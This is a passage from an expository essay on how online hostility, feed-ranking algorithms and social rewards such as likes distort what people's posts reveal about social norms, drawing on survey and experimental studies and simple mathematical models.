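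To study missed cues, Voggeser and colleagues had 650 people complete either a demanding or an easier color-naming task online. Everyone then named the colors in which neutral, negative and taboo words appeared. Taboo words slowed down people who had done the easier task, presumably because they registered that the words were inappropriate, but did not slow down people who had done the demanding one. This is indirect evidence about online hostility, since the researchers measured reaction times rather than what people wrote. The effect was small, and the experiment relied on ego depletion, the disputed idea that using self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it.

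### Evidence that the same people are hostile offline

Bor and Petersen used surveys and experiments to find out why political discussions seem so much more hostile online than face to face. They ran eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark, and asked people about their behavior in both settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated the hostility of online discussions at 0.57 and face-to-face ones at 0.38, while Danes rated them at 0.65 and 0.34.

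When participants described their own conduct, the difference between online and offline hostility disappeared. One survey asked 770 Americans about behavior ranging from making fun of political opponents to threatening or harassing them. The average hostility score was 0.17 in both settings, and people's online and offline scores had a correlation of 0.84. The equal averages matter more here because if everyone became more hostile online by the same amount, the correlation would still be high, but the averages would differ.

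The most hostile people tended to score high on status-driven risk taking, a willingness to take large risks for money or social standing. This trait predicted hostility about equally well online and offline. In one experiment, Bor and Petersen asked people to write a reply that matched the tone of a Facebook post. On average the replies were less hostile than the posts, and people high in status-driven risk taking were no more likely than others to write a reply more hostile than the post. They can evidently control their tone when asked, which suggests that their usual hostility is more a strategy than a loss of control.

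The researchers found only limited evidence that online and offline political discussions attract different people. In two surveys, people low in status-driven risk taking discussed politics less online than offline, but this pattern did not appear in a later survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pattern holds generally, online records contain too little of what mild people say.

Bor and Petersen's main explanation for the perceived difference between online and offline hostility is visibility. Thousands of people can read a stranger's argument on social media, while few would overhear one at a party. Respondents reported witnessing more attacks online than offline, and the difference was greatest for attacks on strangers. It was three times as large for strangers as for friends in Denmark, and twice as large in the United States. Bor and Petersen did not establish how much of the difference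 comes from ranking algorithms and how much from online posts being public and lasting.

One of their experiments also measured norms directly by asking 1,317 Americans to imagine someone making a hostile political remark at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat group or on a public internet forum. People found the remarks equally offensive online and offline, and only very slightly less inappropriate online. An analyst who read a hostile political forum and concluded that Americans accept insults there would probably be wrong.

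Nearly all of the evidence about people's own conduct is self-reported, which is its main weakness. Someone who forgets or plays down their hostility in one setting may do the same for the other, which would make their online and offline behavior look more alike than they are. Bor and Petersen found that people who reported more hostility online also wrote somewhat more hostile replies in an experiment, but they did not check the offline reports against behavior.

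Their questions also asked how often people were hostile, not how hostile they were in each conversation. Someone who argues online half as often as in person, but reports the same number of hostile acts in both, is twice as hostile per argument online. Averaging over all online settings could hide further differences. Bor and Petersen suggest that the fast pace of online talk might increase hostility while its public nature reduces it.

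In a follow-up, *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries, extending the work well beyond the West. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they had stronger status-seeking motivations. The earlier results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Americans and Danes. Like the high correlation, and for the same reason, this finding does not rule out that people are generally somewhat worse online.

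Bor and colleagues also found that people encounter more online hostility in less democratic and less equal countries. Their exploratory analysis suggests that less democratic countries have more status-motivated people and more young men, two groups that are more hostile on average. A correction based on Danish users might therefore not work in other countries, even on the same platform.

### How small the hostile minority is

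Toxic posting is concentrated among few users, as political posting is, but how concentrated depends on the definition of toxic. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, used data covering 18 months of Reddit activity. Only 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, but those accounts wrote a third of all comments, toxic or otherwise.

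For the 3.1% figure, a comment counted as severely toxic only if Google's Perspective software estimated that nine in ten people would see it that way. When Lee and colleagues lowered the cut-off to eight in ten, 13.9% of accounts had posted such a comment, and at five in ten, 33.1% had. "A tiny minority" is therefore accurate for accounts that posted the worst abuse, but not for those that posted something half of readers might object to.

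Labeling an account toxic if it has ever posted a toxic comment also makes prolific users look worse. If every comment had a one in a thousand chance of being severely toxic, someone who wrote ten comments would have about a 1% chance of posting at least one severely toxic comment, and someone who wrote a thousand would have about a 63% chance. The "toxic accounts" would then write far more than their share of comments, even though everyone was equally prone to abuse. To show that a few people are more hostile than others, an analyst needs to compare the share of each person's comments that are toxic.

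Milder incivility is much more widespread. Syrjämäki, Ilves and colleagues (2024), in *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication*, surveyed 215 people. In the previous three months, 104 (48%) had posted, shared, liked or shown someone content they considered uncivil. Forty-seven of those 104 said they posted less than once a month or never. In Bor and Petersen's survey of 770 Americans who at least occasionally followed political discussions, only 22% reported no online hostility.

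These results are compatible if a few people write most of the severe abuse and many people are occasionally rude. Counting each person equally would then make a large difference in a study of threats and slurs, and a smaller one in a study of sarcasm.

### How a loud minority misleads people about norms

Users make the same inference as analysts, but without the data. Lee and colleagues told Americans how the Reddit researchers had defined severe toxicity and asked them what share of accounts had posted it. Across three studies with 1,090 participants, the average guess was about 43%, while the actual share was 3.1%. The guess would have been too high even at the loosest cut-off for toxicity.

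Participants understood the definition of toxic. In one study, 185 people sorted 20 real comments well into toxic and non-toxic ones, but 177 of them still overestimated the number of toxic accounts. In another, people guessed that accounts with toxic posts produced 38% of Reddit's content, close to the real figure of 33%. They wrongly assumed that a similar share of users must have produced that content.

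Social media may not be the only reason people overestimate how many users post abuse. People tend to overestimate the size of any small group, and Lee and colleagues found no significant link between time spent on Reddit and the accuracy of people's guesses. News coverage of online abuse could also inflate their estimates.

Whatever its source, the mistake can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that others do not share it. A reader who sees many insults concludes that many people write them, which is a mistake about the descriptive norm, and may then conclude that many people approve of them, which is a mistake about the injunctive norm. Participants in the third study underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content online.

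Lee and colleagues tested whether people would judge others' wishes more accurately after learning how few accounts post toxic comments. They gave a random half of 611 participants the real figures, along with results from two related studies, while the other half read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures did judge others' wishes more accurately. They also felt better and saw less moral decline in the country, but they were no more trusting and no less cynical about people in general.

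Misjudging a norm can also change what people post. Lee and colleagues note from earlier research that people who think a community is harmful may take part less or start behaving worse themselves. Both responses make the record more hostile. If Maria sees insults all day and thinks only she dislikes them, she may keep quiet, and the analyst never sees her disapproval. Someone else may feel free to join in. Cheng and colleagues suggest that troll posts had this effect in their experiment by showing participants that others shared their irritation with the article, which made it seem more acceptable to express.

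If analysts ask survey respondents what "most people here" find acceptable, the answers may repeat the misperception. Analysts need to ask each respondent what they personally find acceptable, then add up the answers.

### Whether people reveal their real values when they stop holding back

All of this assumes that an analyst should correct for disinhibition. But politeness might hide what people really value, so that someone who is courteous at work and cruel online shows their true convictions only online. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak describe an experiment that gives this view some support. People were less willing to answer sensitive questions when an online survey displayed a photo of the person asking. If people are more candid about their private lives when nobody is watching, perhaps they are more candid about their hostility too.

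Suler knew that some people feel more like their "true self" online but rejected the conclusion that the online self is the truer one. The part of a person that holds back anger is as real as the anger. Someone who is shy in person and outgoing online is both, in different settings. There is probably no single online self either, since people behave differently in email, chat and games. Suler also noticed that people are quicker to call a trait "true" when they approve of it.

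This answer is more useful to a therapist, who can work with both sides of a person, than to someone inferring a norm, who has to decide whether that person thinks strangers should be insulted. Bor and Petersen's findings also cast doubt on the premise. If most people are about as hostile online as offline, there isn't much hidden hostility for the internet to reveal.

Suler's account also combines several reasons for restraint, only some of which are evidence of a person's norms. A person may hold back an insult because they would feel guilty or because their boss is in the room. Only the guilt would be evidence that they think insults are wrong. An employee who criticizes a manager's conduct only online may be expressing a sincere view that they were afraid to voice at work. In that case, the online comment is better evidence of their norms than their silence at work.

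The Boltzmann model shows why behavior cannot settle the matter. Let $d$ be how much more a person wants to insult someone than to answer calmly, and let $c$ be the restraint they feel in a given setting. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of an insult is

$$P(\text{insult}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(d - c))}$$

Suppose someone insults people in 5% of arguments in person and 27% online. Then $d - c$ is about $-3$ in person and $-1$ online, so if the desire is the same in both settings, restraint is 2 units weaker online. But the person might have no desire to insult anyone ($d = 0$), with restraint of 3 in person and 1 online, or a strong desire ($d = 2$), with restraint of 5 in person and 3 online. Both cases produce the same behavior, so the analyst couldn't tell them apart by watching for longer. The model also combines guilt and fear in $c$.

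Even a reliable estimate of $d$ would measure a desire, not a norm. Disinhibited behavior can reveal a desire that someone usually hides, but their usual restraint may be better evidence of what they think is right.

### Observing the same people in both settings

Recording how the same people behave online and offline would be the clearest way to separate the two explanations of online hostility. Bor and Petersen call for behavioral data from offline discussions, which their own studies lacked. Some online data already exists. They cite research that linked survey answers to Twitter accounts and found that people who reported more online hostility also posted more toxic tweets, with a correlation of 0.30.

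An experiment could test these explanations by having each participant argue about similar topics once by text and once face to face, in random order. Raters would then judge transcripts of both and calculate the share of each person's remarks that were hostile. If ordinary people change online, most participants' shares should be higher in text. If a few people are hostile everywhere, each person's share should be about the same in both settings, and the same people should be the most hostile in both. There could also be a mixture. Suler expected the online setting to change some people slightly and others dramatically. In that case, an analyst would need to model different people's behavior differently, as well as correct for how much each person posts.

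The sample would have to include people who rarely post and the kind of users platforms ban, since Cheng and colleagues' filter removed many of the people that the second explanation is about. In a laboratory, participants know that someone is watching, which may restore the restraint they usually lose online. Bor and Petersen also doubt that researchers can reproduce the repeated and public nature of online arguments in a laboratory. Recordings of volunteers' everyday arguments, matched with their posts, would be more realistic, but the most hostile people might not volunteer.

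To learn about norms, researchers could later ask the same participants in private whether their own remarks had been acceptable. If someone was ruder by text but thought the rudeness was wrong in both settings, the analyst should correct the behavior model. If someone was equally rude in both and saw nothing wrong with it, their insults would be good evidence of their own view, and researchers would still need to find out how many people share it.

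## How ranking and social rewards change what is seen and done

Even an analyst who knew exactly how hostile each user was could misread the record, because the platform changes it in two further ways. Ranking software determines which posts people see. Likes, shares and replies reward authors, who learn to write more of some kinds of post and fewer of others. An analyst can in principle correct for ranking, since by itself it leaves posts as their authors wrote them, but social rewards change what people write.

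A small calculation separates the two effects. The number of likes that a kind of post collects is

$$\text{likes} = \text{posts written} \times \text{views per post} \times \text{likes per view}$$

Suppose a forum's users write 100 heated posts and 900 calm ones, and readers like 2% of the posts they see, whether heated or calm. The ranking shows each heated post to 300 people and each calm post to 100. Heated posts then make up 10% of what people write but 25% of what they see, and each one collects six likes, compared with two for a calm post. An analyst who knows the view counts can divide likes by views and find that readers like both kinds at the same rate.

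An author who looks only at likes will conclude that readers prefer heated posts. If authors respond by writing 200 heated posts and 800 calm ones, heated posts rise to 43% of what people see. Dividing by views no longer recovers how people wrote before, because they actually wrote the extra heated posts.

### What ranking adds to a feed

Milli and colleagues measured the effect of ranking by comparing two Twitter feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each user and covered the screen so the user could not read them yet. Meanwhile, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

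Participants then rated the tweets in a random order that mixed the two feeds. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility toward political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

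The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What participants rated | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
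| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers reported feeling happier after reading the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This contradicted one of the five main hypotheses. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since platforms choose rankings that bring people back. Because a reader's politics could affect how they judged a tweet, the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and the pattern was similar.

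Users said they wanted the tweets picked by the ranking algorithm very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they wanted the political tweets it picked less. Asking them was necessary because a difference between the two feeds does not by itself show that ranking works against what people want. Someone who follows 500 accounts has no button for "only their angriest tweets", so the algorithm might be making a choice that the user would make if they could. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, time spent and users' stated wishes favor different feeds.

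In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults also distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that would come first in an ideal feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when users could rank a feed by values they chose, its order was not correlated with the engagement-based order.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed ranked by stated preference. Each participant rated roughly twenty tweets, which the researchers scored 1 for "yes, I want tweets like this", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These were less partisan than the tweets in Twitter's feed, expressed more happiness and less anger, and were less often hostile toward opponents.

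However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore create an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The result is also a reason to be careful when inferring norms from survey answers. Someone who thinks that nobody should insult political opponents would object to insults from both sides, but these participants mainly rejected insults aimed at their own side. They may still hold the general norm, because they were asked what they wanted to see, not what people should write.

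The echo-chamber result comes from a small pool of tweets. Engagement-based ranking had chosen about half of the twenty, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to keep. The three-point scale also produced many ties, which the researchers broke at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer leaned toward the reader's own side. An earlier study also found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's political side may be more deliberate than favoring one's race or religion.

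The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past.

### Posts that people answer because they object

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they suggest that users' replies lead the algorithm to show them hostile political posts even if they want fewer.

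The researchers used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism. They measured how important each value was to each user, and a language model trained on human judgments labeled the values expressed in posts. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in that user's feed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

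For posts from accounts the user followed, the average correlation was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their values. But when Epstein and colleagues looked at which of those posts the algorithm promoted into the main "For You" feed, the correlation was −0.150. The algorithm promoted posts about security, tradition and conforming to rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Surveys in many countries have found that people rank caring for those close to them at or near the top of their values, so demoting posts about caring may explain some of the negative correlation.

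The overall figure combines a correlation of −0.229 for Democrats with one of −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlations were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence that X's ranking ran against users' values is therefore solid for Democrats, but for Republicans ranking and values were close to unrelated.

The researchers also recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of these interactions, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, and Messing's reading of that code put the ratio even higher.

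This could create a feedback loop. Suppose Maria replies to a sneering post to tell its author to stop. The algorithm learns that she replies to sneering posts and shows her more of them, so she objects more often. Her reply was unusually good evidence of an injunctive norm because she took the trouble to state her disapproval, but the algorithm treated it as a sign of interest. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the study, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misread angry engagement as "a kind of desire for more."

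The same article overstates its findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up over 93% of the recorded interactions, and they went to posts that matched people's values. The evidence about replies is also limited, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 interactions, which came from 149 people, were replies. The researchers did not test the loop experimentally, and the published weights were more than a year old when they collected the feeds.

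X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported their explanation. In a response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". He said the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make them angry, and that X knew angry replies brought people more of it. In July 2026 the company multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

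An analyst who combines data from before and after that change would be treating two different systems as one. Even if Maria were just as ready to argue with strangers in August as in June, she would leave fewer angry replies because she would see fewer posts to argue with. The analyst could easily mistake the drop for a change in her values or in the norms of the whole platform.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

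The studies by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues compared feeds without changing them. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues ran an experiment with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen part of the group. It hid any text that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This definition of toxicity is much broader than the one behind the figures for severe toxicity on Reddit.

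People used the platforms less when the toxic posts were gone. One of the researchers reports in ProMarket that time on Facebook fell by about 9% and that people saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms, which included reactions, posts and browsing sessions, fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a very small amount. People spent some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit.

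To test whether people wanted the toxic posts, the team ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. If participants enjoyed reading toxic posts, they should have accepted less, but the results were mixed, and for some toxic posts they asked for more. Participants were curious about the comments but not necessarily better off for having seen the posts.

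Hostile content may not always be necessary to keep people engaged. Milli and colleagues cite a 2020s experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared. This can be true even if hiding hostile posts reduces the time people spend on a site, since moving a post is milder than hiding it, and people can spend less time on a site while liking just as many posts.

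The browser extension never hid anything participants wrote, yet the average toxicity of their posts fell. Seeing less hostility made people write less of it, much as Cheng and colleagues found that troll posts made others more likely to troll. Ranking can therefore change how people behave, as well as which behavior others see, even before anyone receives a like.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

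People also learn more directly, from likes and shares. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied two ways people might learn to express moral outrage. One is reinforcement learning, in which people do more of what has brought them rewards. The other, which the researchers call norm learning, is picking up a descriptive norm by seeing how others in their network write and doing the same.

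The team trained software to recognize tweets in which people express anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong and blame someone for it or want them punished. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The rest had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. This second group was less political on the whole.

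The researchers then tested whether the likes and shares on someone's outraged tweets one day predicted how much outrage they expressed the next. They adjusted for how often the person tweeted, their follower count, their outrage over the past week, and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback on outrage doubled, people expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. For example, this is the increase expected from someone who averages five likes and shares per tweet and gets ten for an outraged one.

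The effect is small, but it may understate how much people had already learned. The longer someone had been tweeting, the less they responded to new feedback, as expected if they had done most of their learning earlier. Getting unusually many likes, compared with the previous week's average, predicted more outrage in both groups of users, but getting unusually few predicted less outrage only in the Kavanaugh group. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes on a screen more easily than they notice missing ones, which would make outrage easier to learn than to unlearn.

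Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own politics. These users also responded less to likes, perhaps because they could already see from their feeds how much outrage was usual. But outraged people may also choose extreme networks, and the researchers had not measured how much outrage those networks contained.

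Two experiments, each with 120 participants, addressed these problems. In the first, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Half the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. All participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average.

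On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, people who had seen an outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while people who had seen a neutral feed favored the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one. Both groups then chose outrage more often, with the odds rising by about 10% per round in the neutral-feed group and about 4% in the outraged-feed group, which had less left to learn.

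In the second experiment, participants received likes for tweeting in whichever style their feed had shown, and those who received likes for neutral tweets learned to post more of them. So on a real platform, likes favor outrage only to the extent that outraged posts reach more people or please them more, and ranking controls how many people a post reaches.

The experiments also show that such behavior need not reflect anyone's convictions. Participants chose outraged tweets, written by other people, because those tweets earned likes. An analyst who applied the Boltzmann model to their choices, with outrage and neutrality as the only features, would infer that they had come to value outrage. Unlike the participants, Twitter users are not instructed to collect likes, and many surely mean what they write, but the same choice can come from conviction or from a desire for likes.

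Brady and colleagues measured what people expressed but could not observe what they felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted how outraged they were, and showed the tweets to others. These observers consistently thought the writers were more outraged than the writers had reported. Software trained on human judgments of tweets may inherit this error.

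Public figures have more to gain from likes than most people. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress. Members received far more engagement when they attacked the other party than when they described what they had achieved in office. The Polish party that told Facebook it had turned to negative posts had evidently noticed a similar pattern.

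### How likes change the pace of posting

Social rewards also affect how often people post, and therefore how much of the record each person writes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) models posting frequency with a theory originally used to explain how quickly laboratory animals press a lever for food.

In the model, a user decides how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, for example to find and upload another picture. Waiting also has a cost, because the user misses the likes that a post would have brought. The trade-off can be written as

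$$\text{net reward} = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where $R$ is the number of likes a post receives, $\tau$ (tau) is the time since the previous post, $C$ is how much the user minds the effort, and $\bar{R}$ is the average rate at which the user has come to expect rewards. The two costs are smallest in total when $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$. With $C = 8$ and an expected two likes a day, the best gap is two days. If the user comes to expect eight likes a day, it falls to one day.

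In the model, users learn how long to wait between posts by trial and error rather than by solving this equation. After each post, the model compares the likes received with the two costs. If the result is better than expected, $\bar{R}$ rises, and the model shifts the waiting time in whichever direction has been giving better results. Each user has their own learning rate, starting pace and sensitivity to effort.

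The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model with a constant average gap between posts. The gaps on Instagram were about 18%, or some eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums they were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. One of the four types of user the researchers identified was largely insensitive to likes.

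People might post more and receive more likes at certain times, such as on holiday, without one causing the other. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous images whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes, supposedly from other participants, in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

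If the gaps between posts are 18% shorter, a user writes about 22% more posts over the same period. When two people hold opposite views with equal conviction and one gets more likes, that person will tend to post more, so a count of posts would overstate support for the better-rewarded view. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem if the analyst leaves likes out of the model, because a user who posts faster in response to likes will appear to value posting itself more than before.

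Lindström and colleagues assumed that likes were the reward and tested whether the timing of posts fitted that assumption. They do not exclude other motives, such as self-expression or friendship, and their model does not cover what people post. Habit probably matters too. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues found that a mixture of reward learning and habit fitted Twitter users better than Lindström and colleagues' 2021 model did (*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, 2026).

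Ranking and learning can reinforce each other. William Brady argues in an essay, republished in Scientific American as *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, that algorithms amplify the kinds of posts people are most inclined to learn from, which are prestigious, moral and emotional posts and posts from their own groups. Readers then form a false picture of what others think. This kind of learning may once have helped people cooperate, because a community that notices rule-breakers can discourage them, but a feed full of violations makes rule-breaking seem normal.

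### Why a chronological feed is not a clean baseline

An experiment on X in 2023 shows that ranking affects even the posts people see in a chronological feed of accounts they follow, so studying such feeds does not fully remove its effect. Milli's team and Epstein's team both used posts from followed accounts as their point of comparison.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Beforehand, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table shows these effects in percentage points, each compared with people who kept their original feed.

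| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were, even though the "off" comparison had about three times as many participants. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

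The researchers' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched it on started following conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had and so still saw posts from many of them.

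The chronological feeds provide the most direct evidence. After seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what participants would see in chronological order. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Before the experiment, the groups had not differed in this way. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the estimate comes from a small subset of participants who ran a browser extension.

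During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no detectable change in polarization or political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they switched X's algorithm off. These results don't rule out political effects, because ranking's influence may persist through the accounts people follow, and an experiment that only switches ranking off would miss it.

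Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with, for example in how much control they wanted over what they saw. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics left the results intact, but could not rule out differences in personality. Facebook in 2020 may also have had less effect on its users than X in 2023.

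Ranking affects even a chronological feed, because it influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post. The people who write the posts have spent years learning what earns likes, and ranking helped determine which of their posts earned them. A chronological feed also gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts, so the small minority who write most posts fill most of it.

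For these reasons, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can underestimate the effect of ranking. Suppose 10% of the posts in Maria's feed would be heated if the platform had never ranked anything. After years of ranking, 16% of the posts in her chronological feed are heated, as are 20% of those in her ranked feed. The difference between the two feeds is four percentage points, but the full effect of ranking is ten. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their audit.

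The experiment on X also suggests that ranking can change what people believe. It measured political opinions, not norms, but if seven weeks of ranked posts can affect views of a war, years of them might affect views of how people should treat each other. If Maria came to think that insults are acceptable, partly because of the platform, a private survey could correctly measure her current norm. The analyst would still have to decide whether to infer that norm or the one she held before. Posts from before 2016, when Twitter introduced its feed algorithm, would avoid the influence of that ranking, but likes and retweets could already have influenced them.

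## Why time spent does not show what users want

Time spent would be hard to interpret even if no platform had ever ranked a post. People can keep scrolling when they would rather stop, so a longer session does not always mean a happier user, though platforms tend to treat it that way. Similarly, a party guest can finish a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will take it away, and a host who sees only the empty bowl may refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start from this comparison in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and mathematically model a user with two conflicting sets of preferences. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, but it can still fail because it sees only what users do and can't observe what they get out of it.

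### Two selves in one session

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to each item as it comes. A reflective self ("system 2") looks ahead and compares the session with other ways of spending the time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Four numbers describe a session:

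- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing more from the session.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the reflective self would have gained by doing something else for the time one item takes.

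The session has two parts. The first lasts for as long as the reflective self wants more. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, so the expected number of items is $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$. Each brings a net gain of $v - W$. In the second part, the reflective self has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user sees one extra item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$ and so on, which adds $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ items. Each of these costs $W$ and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives

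$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there, so the user stays away if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose $W = 1$ and $v = 2$. On a platform with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$, a session averages 10 items. The user wants all of them, and the net benefit is 10. On a platform with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 5/6$, a session also averages 10 items, but the reflective self wants only 5 on average, and the impulsive self adds the other 5. The user gains 5 in the first part of the session and loses 5 in the second, so the net benefit is 0.

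On both platforms, people go on to another item nine times for every time they leave. An analyst who applied the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ would therefore infer that, for both groups of users, another item is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more than leaving. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

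The platform could learn a little from how session lengths vary. Single-item sessions make up 10% of all sessions in the first example and about 3% in the second. But even a complete record of session lengths cannot always separate the two selves, because $p$ and $q$ affect it in exactly the same way. If the second platform had $q = 5/6$ and $p = 0.8$ instead, every session length would be as common as before, but the net benefit would be 2 instead of 0.

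The model also explains why people suddenly quit. Imagine that the second platform had started with $p = 0$ and tried out more and more tempting content, while $q$, $v$ and $W$ stayed the same:

| $p$ | Average session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |
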